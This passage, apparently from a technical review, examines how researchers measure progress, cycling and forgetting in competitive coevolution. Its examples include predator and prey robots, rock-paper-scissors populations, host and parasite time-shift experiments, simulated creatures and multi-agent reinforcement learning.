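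In ten new replications with the original robots, the Master Fitness of both sides rose through the run and ended near the maximum. The square of the best replication nearly matched the ideal picture, except in two periods when the prey lost to most of the predators from a few generations earlier. The robots used the same classes of strategy as before but usually kept to one, so evolution could refine it.

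To test whether these robots were really better, the authors played the best predator and the best prey from each replication, as judged by its own Master Tournament, against the champions of ordinary coevolution. The hall-of-fame champions did somewhat better, but by less than one would expect from the difference between the matrices.

In the next experiment, the prey had a camera with a 240-degree view. Without it, they could not detect a predator approaching from the left or right rear, which limited how far any one strategy could improve. Some prey in the original runs circled on the spot and raced off once they detected a predator. This was a promising compromise, but they sometimes detected the predator too late. With the camera, ordinary coevolution no longer fell into a cycle, and the Master Fitness of both predators and prey rose.

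The hall of fame improved the tournament results further in this setting, especially for the prey. In the head-to-head contests, however, its champions tended to lose to those of ordinary coevolution. Nolfi and Floreano describe how each group fared against the two kinds of opponent, and from this one can work out which training method came out ahead in each comparison:

| Comparison | Prey without camera | Prey with camera |
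|---|---|---|
| Predators, against ordinary prey | Hall of fame | Ordinary |
| Predators, against hall-of-fame prey | Hall of fame | Ordinary |
| Prey, against ordinary predators | Hall of fame | Ordinary |
| Prey, against hall-of-fame predators | Hall of fame | Hall of fame |

The reversal is complete only for the predators. Which prey were better depended on the predators they faced.

None of these comparisons is precise. Each group had ten predators and ten prey, one of each per replication. The paper emphasizes that results varied widely between replications, and it reports standard deviations but no significance tests. The data support the claim that a large improvement in the matrix brought no clear advantage against outside opponents, but they give weaker support to the claim that the hall of fame made the robots worse.

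Later experiments leave the value of a hall of fame uncertain. For *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca ran ten much longer replications with a plain hall of fame, using predator and prey robots with more complex controllers. They found overall progress, with setbacks. Robots from the end of the run did better against older opponents, but only those from the last 40% of the run. When they tested champions from four training methods against each other, those trained with the hall of fame had the lowest average scores, although not significantly below the next method. None of the four methods was ordinary coevolution, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hall of fame is better than none.

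With the camera, ordinary coevolution produced improvement over many generations without falling into a cycle, though this does not prove global progress. The result also qualifies a later summary by Simione and Nolfi (2019), who write that competitive experiments had shown no long-term global progress and that most had ended in cycles of similar strategies. They cite the 1998 study among their examples, and their summary fairly describes the original robots.

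### Why a better matrix can accompany weaker robots

Each Master Tournament uses opponents from its own run, so scores from different runs are not directly comparable. If one run's prey are poor, its predators can catch 90% of them and still be worse than predators that catch 40% of another run's excellent prey. The slopes of the curves are not directly comparable either. A slope shows how much better the late champions are than the early ones against that run's opponents, and it can be steep because the first champions were very weak.

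The hall of fame makes the comparison more lopsided because it trains robots on the kind of contest the tournament later scores. Nearly all the opponents in a late champion's row could have been drawn for its ancestors during selection. Ordinary coevolution trains a lineage only against opponents that are recent at the time, so a late champion's results against old opponents test what it has retained. Miconi and Channon similarly read the 1998 results as clearer historical progress without overall superiority.

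The robots themselves might also be weaker, because recent champions become a smaller part of the archive as it grows. At generation 20, about five of an individual's ten opponents come from the last ten generations, and at generation 100 only about one does. Nolfi and Floreano argue that this reduces the pressure to counter the other side's latest improvements, which is what drives an arms race. When ordinary coevolution cycles, that loss may be acceptable because the archive stabilises the strategies. When the prey had a camera, ordinary coevolution was already improving, so there was less to gain from an archive. This explanation fits both settings, but Nolfi and Floreano did not test it separately, for example by mixing old and recent opponents in different proportions.

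They also question whether cycling is a failure. If no single strategy works against everything the other side can do, the best a population can manage is to switch to whatever beats its current opponents, and a lineage that can switch quickly has an advantage. The hall-of-fame runs with the original robots weaken this argument somewhat, because they produced slightly more general champions with the same sensors and networks. The cycling populations had therefore probably not reached the limit of what was possible.

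Even the general champions had weaknesses that the matrices did not show. Nolfi and Floreano froze the best robots, including those from the hall of fame, and evolved new opponents from scratch against one frozen robot at a time. In the settings described so far, the new opponents always reached optimal or nearly optimal performance within 100 generations. They were specialists that could beat one champion and others like it. So a robot could do well against every generation of its own run and still lose almost every time to an opponent evolved specifically to beat it.

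The same test gave a different result when the robots had light sensors instead of cameras, each carried a lamp, and the arena was larger and contained 13 obstacles. In eight of ten attempts, the best predators evolved against a frozen prey caught it less than 15% of the time. Yet in nine of the ten original runs, the best coevolved predator caught the best coevolved prey at least 25% of the time. The prey were therefore beatable, but the first random predators almost never caught them, so selection had almost no successes to build on. Failure to evolve a winning opponent may therefore be due to a poor search or to a strong champion.

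## Rock-paper-scissors: can the plots tell cycling from random drift?

Nolfi and Floreano identified the cycle in their robots by watching the champions and seeing old strategies return. In most studies, plots were easier to obtain than such observations. Published CIAO plots often showed an irregular patchwork rather than the even gradation of steady progress or the stripes of regular cycling, and some researchers took the patchwork as a sign of cycling. In 2004 Cartlidge and Bullock tested this inference on rock-paper-scissors, a game simple enough that they could examine the strategies directly and check what the populations had done.

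### Two kinds of player, with and without selection

Each experiment evolved two separate populations for 256 generations, with every individual playing ten-bout games against every member of the other population.

| | Move probabilities | State machines | State machines, no selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players per population | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Choice of parents | Best of five | Best of three | At random |
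| What the populations did | Cycled about every 40 generations | Cycled irregularly | Drifted |
| CIAO plot | Diagonal stripes | Irregular patchwork | Irregular patchwork |

In the simplest version, a player's genotype was three numbers, its percentage chances of choosing rock, paper and scissors. Mutation could shift these chances a little at a time, so each population adapted smoothly to the other. At generation 120, population B's champion always played paper. Within five generations, A's champion was playing mostly scissors. B then turned to rock, and by generation 140 A's champion was playing paper 90% of the time. B moved on to scissors and A to rock, and by generation 165 B's champion was playing paper again, 91% of the time. The stripes were visible in the raw plot and clearer after image processing.

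The players in the second version were finite-state machines, small networks of nodes that each represent a move. A machine plays the move of its current node, then follows a link to the next node based on the opponent's move. Every lineage began as a single-node machine, which always played the same move. Mutations could add or remove nodes, change a node's move or redirect a link. Many mutations had no effect on behaviour, and others changed it completely. A small change in behaviour could require several mutations at once.

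The state machines still cycled. Between generations 22 and 57, B's champions went from scissors to paper to rock and back to scissors. But each strategy lasted for an unpredictable time before an abrupt change, so the CIAO plot became a patchwork of uniform blocks with sharp edges. Cartlidge and Bullock call this pattern "tartan".

In the third version, they kept the machines and mutations but gave every individual the same chance of reproducing, whatever its score. Without selection, the populations could only drift. The plot again had a tartan pattern. It looked somewhat less regular, but the authors did not measure the difference.

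They show one run of each version, which they describe as representative. One example of each is enough to prove that both irregular cycling and drift can produce a tartan plot, but not to determine whether a statistical measure applied to many runs could separate them.

### What a tartan pattern does show

The shade of a cell depends only on the two strategies that meet in it. If a champion's strategy lasts for ten generations, ten neighbouring rows look alike, and a sudden change alters the whole next row. In Cartlidge and Bullock's example, the champions of two populations, A and B, both play rock from generation 50. If A's champions switch to paper at generation 55 and B's to scissors at generation 60, the draws form a grey rectangle of 5 by 10 cells. A tartan pattern therefore indicates that strategies lasted for a while and changed abruptly. Those changes can come from selection or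 from chance, and they may or may not follow a repeating order.

Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 CIAO plots of real data in the literature. Ten were tartan, eight showed progress, and four were nearly uniform in shade, which indicates no progress. None had the regular stripes that Cliff and Miller had drawn as the signature of cycling.

This weakens any claim of cycling based only on a tartan plot. Cartlidge and Bullock name three papers by Floreano and Nolfi from 1997 and 1998 that used such plots as supporting evidence. The 1998 conclusion still stands because Floreano and Nolfi also saw the robots' strategies return. A tartan plot remains good evidence against steady progress, because if the population were steadily improving, the results would depend on the opponent's age.

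### Disengagement and irregular cycles

Regular stripes require a nearly constant period, and Cartlidge and Bullock argue that evolving populations will seldom have one. A population has to find each counter-strategy by mutation, and the time this takes can vary widely.

The search is especially unpredictable during disengagement, when one side wins every contest. If evaders discover a hiding place that no pursuer can find, both populations drift until a mutant happens to score differently from the rest.

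The state machines disengaged twice in the stretch that Cartlidge and Bullock examined most closely. At generation 23, A's champion played rock and B's played paper, but A's champions did not adopt scissors until generation 37. For most of that time, scores within each population hardly varied. By generation 48, everyone in A played scissors and everyone in B played rock. A's champions then switched to rock, although paper would have won. A mutant that only draws still has an advantage when the rest of its population is losing, so disengagement can disturb the order of a cycle as well as its timing.

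A rough calculation suggests that the stripes would fade within about two cycles. A full cycle takes six switches, three by each population. If each switch waits for a mutation that has the same small chance of arising in every generation, the length of a cycle has a standard deviation of 1/√6, or 41%, of its mean. Over two cycles the standard deviation grows to 58% of the mean cycle length, enough to blur dark stripes into pale ones. Only opponents from roughly the last cycle would then show a pattern. The processed plot of the state machines did have a single diagonal band next to the long edge, but Cartlidge and Bullock warn that it may be an artefact of the boundary between the dark plot and its white background.

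Their fourth experiment supports the explanation. They reproduced a simulation by Kerr and colleagues of three strains of *E. coli* bacteria on a 100-by-100 grid. A toxic strain kills a sensitive one, the sensitive strain outgrows a resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxic one. The CIAO plot, based on the strains' densities in one small patch over 5,000 time steps, had clear diagonal stripes. All three strains were always present somewhere on the grid, so a successful competitor only had to spread into the patch and didn't have to arise by mutation first.

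### Looking at the strategies themselves

A drifting population can also return to old strategies, so an experimenter has to check whether they come back in a similar order. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend using CIAO plots together with other displays, each of which requires different knowledge of the game:

| Tool | What it displays | What the experimenter needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Event plot | The generations in which chosen events occur | Which events would mark the stages of a cycle |
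| Strategy trajectory | The chance of each move over time | How to describe any player by a few numbers |
| Image filter | Large-scale stripes in the CIAO plot | Nothing about the game, but roughly how large the features are |

The event plot marks each generation in which B's champion plays rock, or A's champion plays paper, with a probability above 0.66. In a cycle, rock in B should lead to paper in A. In the run with state machines, paper in A followed all six episodes of rock in B, although A also turned to paper twice without rock appearing in B first. If the six episodes of rock and eight of paper were in random order, paper would come directly after every episode of rock in only 28 of 3,003 arrangements, about 1%.

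This figure overstates the evidence, because a champion is the best scorer against current opponents. If A contains a few paper players, one of them is likely to become champion whenever B plays rock, even without evolution. The run without selection is a fairer baseline. Its event plot showed no obvious repeated sequence, and knowing one population's strategy did not help predict the other's.

Strategy trajectories are easy to draw for players whose genotype consists of three probabilities. For the state machines, Cartlidge and Bullock had to average each machine's moves over every possible sequence of opposing moves (59,049 in a ten-bout game). This average discards how a machine reacts to its opponent. A machine that copies its opponent's last move averages about equal amounts of rock, paper and scissors, so it looks the same as a player that chooses at random. Yet an opponent that repeats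 rock, paper, scissors beats the copier in every bout after the first. A cycle among such reactive strategies could therefore be invisible in the trajectory.

The image filter blurs the plot, finds the boundaries between light and dark areas, and turns the result into pure black and white. It made the stripes of the simplest version stand out, but the results for the other two were unclear. The authors chose its settings by trial and error. This type of filter picks out features of a particular size, so it produces blobs of about that size even from random noise. An experimenter who adjusts the settings until stripes appear therefore needs to apply the same settings to a run without selection.

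### Recurrence plots

Recurrence plots mark every pair of times at which a system was in nearly the same state, and they don't involve contests. Physicists introduced them in 1987. Users at first had to find patterns by eye, as *Historical Review of Recurrence Plots* (2017) recounts, but within a few years researchers had added numerical measures based on the plots' diagonal lines.

Suppose a population goes through strategies A, B, C, D and later repeats that sequence. The second pass produces a diagonal line of four marked cells. A strategy that returns and stays for three generations produces a vertical line. Diagonal lines matter most for detecting cycles because they show that strategies returned in the same order.

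Long stays in one strategy make the plots harder to interpret. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), a study of where people direct their gaze, illustrates the possible textures with an artificial series in which periodic cycling gives diagonal bands, long stays give square blocks, and irregular switching gives scattered points. An irregular cycle with long stays would also look blocky. One solution is to record only the changes of strategy, so that nine generations of rock count the same as two. Each change in rock-paper-scissors can go in one of two directions, and unbiased drift takes the direction of the cycle half the time. Ten changes in a row in that direction would then happen by chance about once in 1,000 runs.

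In the simulated markets of *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, each of 60 traders has a strategy given by a number between −1 and 1, and the market's state is the list of those numbers. Cliff, the paper's author, counts two states as the same if the traders' numbers differ by less than about 0.05 on average (as a root mean square). Five of the six 1,500-day sessions returned to earlier states by this standard, and Cliff calls them cyclic. This is a looser use of the word, because the market can return to an earlier state without passing through the same states in the same order. Random drift would seldom bring 60 numbers back so close to their old values, so the returns need an explanation. But the traders' strategies often settle at a few preferred values, and moving back and forth between these could produce returns without a cycle.

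Recurrence plots are much harder to use when traders evolve whole programs instead of single numbers. In *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races*, Alexandrov, Cliff and Figuero (2021) give the example of a rule that subtracts 34 from the best price in the market and another that subtracts 14 and then 20. Both quote the same price, but a comparison of their code would miss the recurrence. A person can simplify formulas this short, but Alexandrov and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever be able to reduce all equivalent programs to a single standard form when the strategies are more elaborate. They were therefore exploring CIAO plots again, while acknowledging the complications Cartlidge and Bullock had found.

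An experimenter can also compare checkpoints by their results instead of their code. If the opponents are varied, two checkpoints with nearly identical rows in the cross-play matrix can count as a recurrence, however different their programs are. This works most naturally for one-on-one games, whereas in a market a trader's profit depends on everyone else who is trading.

### Biologists' time-shift experiments

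Biologists can run a similar tournament with organisms that survive storage. In a time-shift experiment, they expose hosts from one date to parasites from earlier dates, the same date and later dates. As in simulations, holding one side constant reveals changes that contests between contemporaries can hide (*The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*).

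Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, showed how to interpret the results by plotting the parasites' average success against the time shift D. D is how many generations later the parasites come from than the hosts. Each point on the curve is the average along one diagonal of the cross-play matrix. In an arms race, parasites keep accumulating useful mutations, so the curve rises from the distant past to the distant future. Under fluctuating selection, rare types have an advantage until they become common, so the curve goes up and down.

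Their model of fluctuating selection has two types of host and two of parasite, whose frequencies oscillate with period T. If the hosts' oscillation has amplitude A, the parasites' has amplitude A′, and the parasites lag behind by an angle C (a full cycle being 2π), the parasites' average success is

W(D) = 1/2 + A A′ cos(C − 2πD/T).

Take a cycle of 12 generations with the parasites an eighth of a cycle behind (C = π/4), and amplitudes of 0.3. An experimenter who tests only one time shift in each direction could reach three different conclusions about the same populations:

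| Time shift | Past parasites | Contemporary | Future parasites | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 generations | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.59 | Arms race |
| 6 generations | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Fluctuating selection |
| 12 generations | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | No change |

Gandon and colleagues therefore recommend measuring over long periods. Pooling samples from several generations causes a different problem, because it flattens the curve while keeping its shape. The swing shrinks to about 40% of its full size if each sample spans half a cycle, and to zero if each sample spans a whole cycle.

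Gandon and colleagues apply the model to two experiments. In one, bacteria and the viruses that infect them evolved together in a laboratory, and the curve rose even over long time shifts, as in an arms race. In the other, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007, *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*) revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from layers of mud. Over about 30 years, parasites infected the fleas of their own time better than earlier or later fleas. In the model, this can happen only if the parasites lag by less than a quarter of a cycle, so Gandon and colleagues infer that the parasites were adapting faster than their hosts.

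The water-flea result rules out a simple arms race in infectivity, but a single peak is weak evidence of cycling. Parasites that lost their ability to infect old hosts while adapting to new ones would also do best against contemporaries, without returning to any earlier type. A second peak further back is better evidence. *Co‐evolutionary dynamics between a defensive microbe and a pathogen* reports a hint of one. Protective microbes from the eighth round of evolution suppressed a pathogen better than those from the fifth, but so did microbes from the fourth. The paper infers that the types common in round eight had also been common in round four. Different types with similar effects could explain the result equally well.

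A population can also change from one pattern to the other. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) reports that fluctuating selection became more important as bacteria and viruses continued to coevolve. A curve averaged over a whole run would mix the two phases, so separate curves for the early and late parts are safer.

Gandon and colleagues' method separates arms races from fluctuating selection, both of which involve selection. To detect drift, an experimenter could average the diagonals of a CIAO plot and compare the resulting curve with curves from many runs without selection. An irregular cycle should produce a clear swing at short time shifts that fades at longer ones. Drift should produce a nearly flat curve, apart from a small rise because each champion is chosen for its score against contemporaries. The experimenter would not have to describe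 the strategies but would need repeated runs, which Cartlidge and Bullock did not report.

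## Simulated creatures and robots: testing champions against opponents from other runs

Repeated runs also supply opponents that an agent's ancestors never met. Miconi and Channon used such opponents to test simulated creatures, some of which had perfect records within their own run. Each creature is made of rigid blocks joined by hinges. Evolution shapes both its body and the neural network that moves it, much as in the virtual creatures that Karl Sims introduced in 1994. Two creatures start on opposite sides of a cube and compete for control of it. When time runs out, a creature's score is its distance from the cube minus its opponent's. The two scores sum to zero, and the lower one wins.

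Every run had two populations and lasted 500 generations. In each generation, all members of a population competed against the current champion of the other population. The creature with the best score became the new champion, and offspring replaced half of the population.

### Fifty champions instead of 500

A full Master Tournament for such a run takes 250,000 contests, each a physical simulation. Miconi and Channon considered this too much computation, so they kept roughly every tenth champion of each population, which left a 50-by-50 matrix of 2,500 contests.

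Miconi and Channon call the result "coarse-grained" and argue that it loses only short-term detail. This is reasonable for slow trends, apart from the risk of aliasing. They also argue that the smaller matrix can be easier to read because irrelevant detail disappears, but this is less certain. In physics, coarse-graining usually means averaging over neighbours, which reduces noise. Miconi and Channon instead kept one champion in ten and dropped the rest, so an unusual champion from a sampled generation fills a whole row or column. A type of creature that appears in only one column may have been champion for a single generation or for as many as 19.

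In Miconi and Channon's matrix, the columns are champions of population 1 and the rows are champions of population 2. Later columns are further right, and later rows are further up. A dark cell is a win for population 1 and a light cell is a win for population 2. Miconi and Channon look for two features in this matrix.

Champions with nearly identical columns in the matrix are probably similar creatures. Miconi and Channon infer that population 1 in their first example had settled on one type of creature and was only fine-tuning it, because the columns after the twelfth looked much alike. Columns 31 and 46 were exceptions, and only these two champions could beat the opponents in rows 41 to 43.

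The other feature is a win followed by a loss. If a dark cell has a light cell immediately to its right, a champion of population 1 lost to an opponent that the previous champion in the table beat. A light cell with a dark cell directly above it shows the same kind of loss for population 2. Some of these losses last for one sample, and others are permanent.

### The champion that beat everyone and lost its title

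In the first example, the eleventh sampled champion of population 2 beat all 50 sampled champions of population 1, including the 39 that came after it. Miconi and Channon call it the champion of generation 11 because of its place in the table, but it lived around generation 110 of the run. By the twelfth sample, population 2 was losing to population 1's current champions. Population 2's earlier champions, in rows 9 to 11, would have easily beaten those opponents up to at least the eighteenth sample.

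The scores used for selection explain the replacement. Suppose the old champion finishes two units closer to the cube than the current opponent and would finish one unit closer than the next type of opponent. A rival that finishes three units closer than the current opponent becomes champion, even though it would lose to the next type. The matrix records only who won, so it shows the same result for both creatures against the current opponent and doesn't show why the rival replaced the old champion.

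Miconi and Channon call this over-specialisation. Population 2 evolved creatures that did better against the current opponent, and population 1 then evolved a counter-strategy that beat them. Selection could not have preserved the old champion's advantage, because the opponents it would have helped against did not exist yet.

The selection rule explains any single change of champion, since a creature can lose the title only to one that scores better against the current opponent. The matrix does not show how the wider ability disappeared. The samples are about ten generations apart, so the ability may have disappeared in one replacement or gradually over several. A full table of the 30 generations around the change would take only 900 contests and could show which happened.

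Miconi and Channon identify a second way to lose an ability, which they call "confusion". Around the twenty-fifth sample of another run, population 1 produced a new type of champion that won more often, and population 2's champion began to lose to a wide range of opponents. Apparently nothing in population 2 could beat the new type, so the creature that lost to it least badly became population 2's champion, and that creature happened to be poor against most other opponents.

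In a case like this, a different individual may have become champion while the rest of the population kept its abilities. A matrix of champions cannot show whether this happened or the whole population declined.

### Whole generations instead of champions

Bader-Natal and Pollack's table averages results over the whole population, so the averages would fall if the whole population had lost an ability but would hardly change if an odd creature had merely become champion.

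For two populations of 100 over 500 generations, this table takes 2.5 billion contests, 10,000 times as many as the table of champions. Sampling only every tenth generation reduces the number to 25 million. Bader-Natal and Pollack also suggest a sliding window, so that each generation meets only recent ones. With a window of ten sampled generations, their formula gives 9 million contests.

They then reduce the table to a curve for each population. At each point in the run, they compare the results of the newest and oldest generations in memory against every opposing generation in memory, and average these comparisons. A positive value means that the newest generation does better than the oldest against the same opponents. The calculation leaves out the generations in between, so brief fluctuations there do not affect it.

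The result depends heavily on the size of the window. Take a learner that has played rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper and scissors in turn, and let the comparison be the difference in average score:

| Checkpoints in memory | Newest | Oldest | Newest's average | Oldest's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | scissors | paper | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| 3 | scissors | rock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
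| 4 | scissors | scissors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | scissors | paper | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 6 | scissors | rock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With two checkpoints in memory, the measure stays at +0.5 for as long as the cycle lasts, so the learner appears to keep improving. The measure is informative only if the window covers at least one full cycle, and even then some window lengths show a small false gain. Bader-Natal and Pollack likewise show one simulation with two window sizes and warn that the two would probably lead to drastically different conclusions.

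Bader-Natal and Pollack claim that tables of champions are not sufficient to detect the common failures of coevolution. This is too strong for lost abilities, which Miconi and Channon found in a table of champions. Averaging results over a whole generation also hides information. A generation scores 0.5 if every member wins half its contests, but also if half the members always win and the rest always lose. The difference matters to an experimenter who plans to use only the best agent.

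### The dominance tournament

Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's dominance tournament, which they proposed in 2002, keeps much less information than the table of champions. Miconi and Channon describe the procedure. For a single population:

1. The champion of the first generation is the first dominant strategy.
2. Each later champion plays the dominant strategies found so far.
3. If it beats all of them, it joins the list. Otherwise the experimenter discards it.

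With two populations, a new dominant strategy has to beat all the dominant strategies of the other population. Each new dominant strategy is marked by a tick on a time axis.

If a run of 500 generations produces 15 dominant strategies, the procedure needs fewer than 7,500 pairings, while a complete single-population table needs 124,750. The actual number is even lower because the list starts short and a candidate can drop out after its first loss.

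For a single population, the list cannot contain a cycle of wins, because every member beats all the earlier ones. Ranking champions by total wins does not rule out cycles, since a champion with 499 wins ranks above one with 498 even if it lost their match.

The short list leaves out most of what distinguishes one kind of failure from another. The six-checkpoint examples of cycling, steady improvement and forgetting give these lists:

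| Learner | Dominant checkpoints | Another learner with the same list |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 1 and 2 | One that stopped changing after checkpoint 2 |
| Steady improvement | 1 to 6 | None that stopped improving |
| Forgetting | 1 to 5 | One that stopped changing after checkpoint 5 |

New ticks are good evidence that a run has not merely cycled. A gap without ticks could come from cycling, forgetting or stagnation. Miconi and Channon similarly object that the method discards a lot and that nobody knows how precisely the ticks capture the course of a run.

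The list also depends on the order in which champions appear. If Miconi's agent Z, which beats only A, is the champion of the first generation, A can never join the list, even though it beats every other agent. Stanley and Miikkulainen allow that some earlier champions may beat the current dominant strategy, but regard them as idiosyncratic, like parasites that specialise in one host. That description would fit Z, but the list does not show which of two agents is the parasite.

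### Clean records against outsiders

Both alternatives still use opponents from a single run. Miconi and Channon propose cross-validating by also testing each champion against champions from other runs. Both sides in the cube contest have the same task, so any two creatures can compete, even if they come from different populations.

They sampled 50 champions from each of the four populations in the two runs described above. Each champion competed against all 150 champions from the other three populations. Of these opponents, 100 came from the other run and 50 came from the population it had evolved against in its own run.

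In population 2 of the first run, several champions, including 11, 28 to 30, 34 and 36, had beaten all 50 opponents from their own run, so a Master Tournament would rate them equal. Against the larger field, champions 34 and 36 came close to the maximum of 150 wins, while champions 11 and 28 to 30 scored much lower. Since they had all beaten the same 50 opponents, the whole difference came from the 100 creatures of the other run.

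Within the run, champion 11 looked unbeatable, and losing it gave population 1 the upper hand for a while. But its own population later produced champions that beat many more opponents from other runs, so champion 11 was unbeatable only against the opponents this run happened to produce.

Champions' records against their own opponents were equally misleading for comparing the two runs. Three champions in population 1 of the second run had perfect records, while none in population 1 of the first run did. But after the tenth sample, all the second run's population 1 champions did much worse in the larger test than the first run's. This is probably because the first run's population 1 had evolved against stronger opponents, from the line that produced champions 34 and 36.

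Two runs provide limited evidence about the creatures in general, but they prove that creatures with perfect records within their own runs can differ greatly in strength. The test required a modest number of extra contests, about 10,000 beyond the two matrices.

### Pairs of neural networks that trained apart

Deep-learning researchers have a test based on the same idea. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents by independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns by trial and error and treats the other as part of its environment. They repeated each experiment several times, changing only the random seed, and then had player 1 from every run play with player 2 from every run.

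They call the resulting table a joint policy correlation matrix. Its rows and columns are separate runs, whereas those of a checkpoint matrix are different times in one run. The main diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold pairs of strangers. Each cell gives the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O the mean of the other cells, the proportional loss is

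R = (D − O) / D.

In one matrix D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, so playing with a stranger cost 34.2% of the reward.

The agents played three games on a grid, where they could see only the area around them. In laser tag, an agent scored a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In gathering, agents collected apples. In pathfind, both received a point when both had reached their destinations. The last column gives the loss after a different training method, in which agents learned against mixtures of opponents:

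| Game and map | Trained together | Strangers | Loss | Loss after training on mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

For the small3 map, the paper reports losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not follow from the averages beside them. The table uses the averages instead.

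The laser-tag loss was greater on larger maps, where agents could see a smaller share of the map at once. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that independent learners overfit to each other. They presume that the other two games showed almost no loss because those games need no coordination.

The same agents appear on and off the diagonal, so the loss must come from which agents play together, not from a difference in their average strength.

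The loss is harder to interpret in a competitive game. In laser tag, the tagger gains a point and the target loses none, so the combined reward counts tags by either side. A pair could score highly together because each agent had learned where to find the other and neither had learned to hide. The drop in combined reward against opponents from other runs shows that behaviour was fitted to the training partner, but not that an agent would lose to those opponents. Showing that would require each player's separate reward.

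To reduce the loss, Lanctot and colleagues trained a hierarchy of agents in which each learned against a weighted mixture of the other player's policies at its own and lower levels. On the small4 map, three levels brought the loss down to 24.6%, five to 15.6% and ten to 15.0%, so most of the reduction came in the first five levels. Rewards with familiar partners fell much less, from 20.15 to 18.72 on that map.

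### Using unfamiliar opponents during training

Tests against unfamiliar opponents can also decide which agents survive. Luca Simione and Nolfi built an evolutionary method that does this, the Generalist algorithm, and describe it in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. They kept 80 predators and 80 prey. In each phase, ten agents of one species evolved for 100 generations against ten of the 80 opponents. The ten evolved agents and the 80 originals were then tested against all 80 opponents, and the best 80 survived. An agent that had improved against its ten training opponents but got worse against the other 70 would usually not survive.

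The ten training opponents had to be varied, so the algorithm grouped opponents that had similar results against all 80 agents and took the fittest from each group. Miconi and Channon compared results in the same way, but by eye.

Simione and Nolfi ran five replications of 150,000 generations and played robots from every 10,000th generation against each other. The final predators scored about 0.25 against contemporary prey and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against contemporary predators and 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000.

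The test for historical progress was whether robots did significantly better against old opponents than against current ones. Predators of generation 130,000 did better against prey of generation 70,000 than against prey of their own time. This comparison holds the predators fixed and changes the prey, so it shows that the prey had improved. The matching test for prey shows that the predators had improved. The evidence supports progress in both species, although each test shows improvement in the opponents rather than in the robots being tested.

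Simione and Nolfi tested for global progress by holding the opponents fixed, so that generations could be compared directly. They tested every generation of predators against the prey of generation 150,000, and every generation of prey against the predators of that generation. They report global progress up to generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey.

Their table also shows that predators of generation 140,000 did significantly better than those of generation 30,000, but not significantly better than those of generation 40,000 or any later one. With only five replications, the test could have missed moderate gains, so this is weak evidence that the predators had stopped improving, but it does show that most of the detectable progress came early.

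A control method in which every agent evolved against all 80 opponents, with none held back, showed neither historical nor global progress in the tests. However, the global test used later opponents from the same run, which are a biased sample.

### Four algorithms on the same predators and prey

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compares the Generalist algorithm with three methods that train against archives of old opponents. Nolfi and Pagliuca ran ten replications of each, with 75 billion simulation steps per replication. This total included the steps the Generalist algorithm used for its extra tests, so it had no computing advantage.

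- Archive draws opponents at random from a hall of fame.
- Maxsolve* limits the size of the archive, to at most 25,000 opponents, and removes members that do no better than another member against opponents from any period.
- Archive* evolves ten separate populations that share one archive, which makes the stored opponents more varied.
- Generalist uses no archive. In this version, every 20 generations the ten agents in training met all 80 current opponents, and those that did better than the worst members of the population replaced them.

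A predator's score is the fraction of the 1,000-step contest remaining when it catches the prey, so earlier catches score higher and a predator that never catches the prey scores zero. The prey's score is one minus the predator's.

Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into ten phases and played robots from the start and end of each phase against opponents from all these points. These results measure historical progress and give an indication of global progress. To test the final robots against champions from independent runs, they chose the best predator and the best prey from the last 40 generations of each run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey.

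| Algorithm | Phases over which the last robots did steadily better against older opponents | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 4 of 10 | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 4 of 10 | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 3 (predators) and 5 (prey) | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 10 of 10 | 0.572 | 0.720 |

With all four methods, later robots usually did better against future opponents than earlier robots had, so every method made progress over the run as a whole. Only the Generalist algorithm produced improvement from each phase to the next. With the three archive methods, the robots got worse in some phases, though less often than they improved. The abstract states both that all four methods lead to global progress in the long term and that only the Generalist algorithm can produce global progress during evolution. These statements are consistent because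 the second concerns uninterrupted progress, which is how the paper's conclusion words it.

The Generalist runs may still have had setbacks that the matrices don't show. Each matrix is an average over ten replications, which can hide setbacks in individual runs, as the averages in the 1998 study did. The matrices also compare robots a tenth of a run apart, so shorter setbacks would not appear. The archive methods' setbacks were large enough to remain visible after averaging, but any in the Generalist runs may have been smaller.

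The test with 40 champions on each side is the stronger evidence for ranking the methods, because every predator faced the same 40 prey, 39 of them from runs other than its own. Generalist champions did significantly better than all others in both roles, and Archive* champions did significantly better than Archive champions. Nolfi and Pagliuca also conclude that Archive* outperforms Maxsolve*, but the differences in their pairwise tests were 0.04 (p = 0.112) and 0.12 (p = 0.044), and neither is significant at their threshold of 0.0167.

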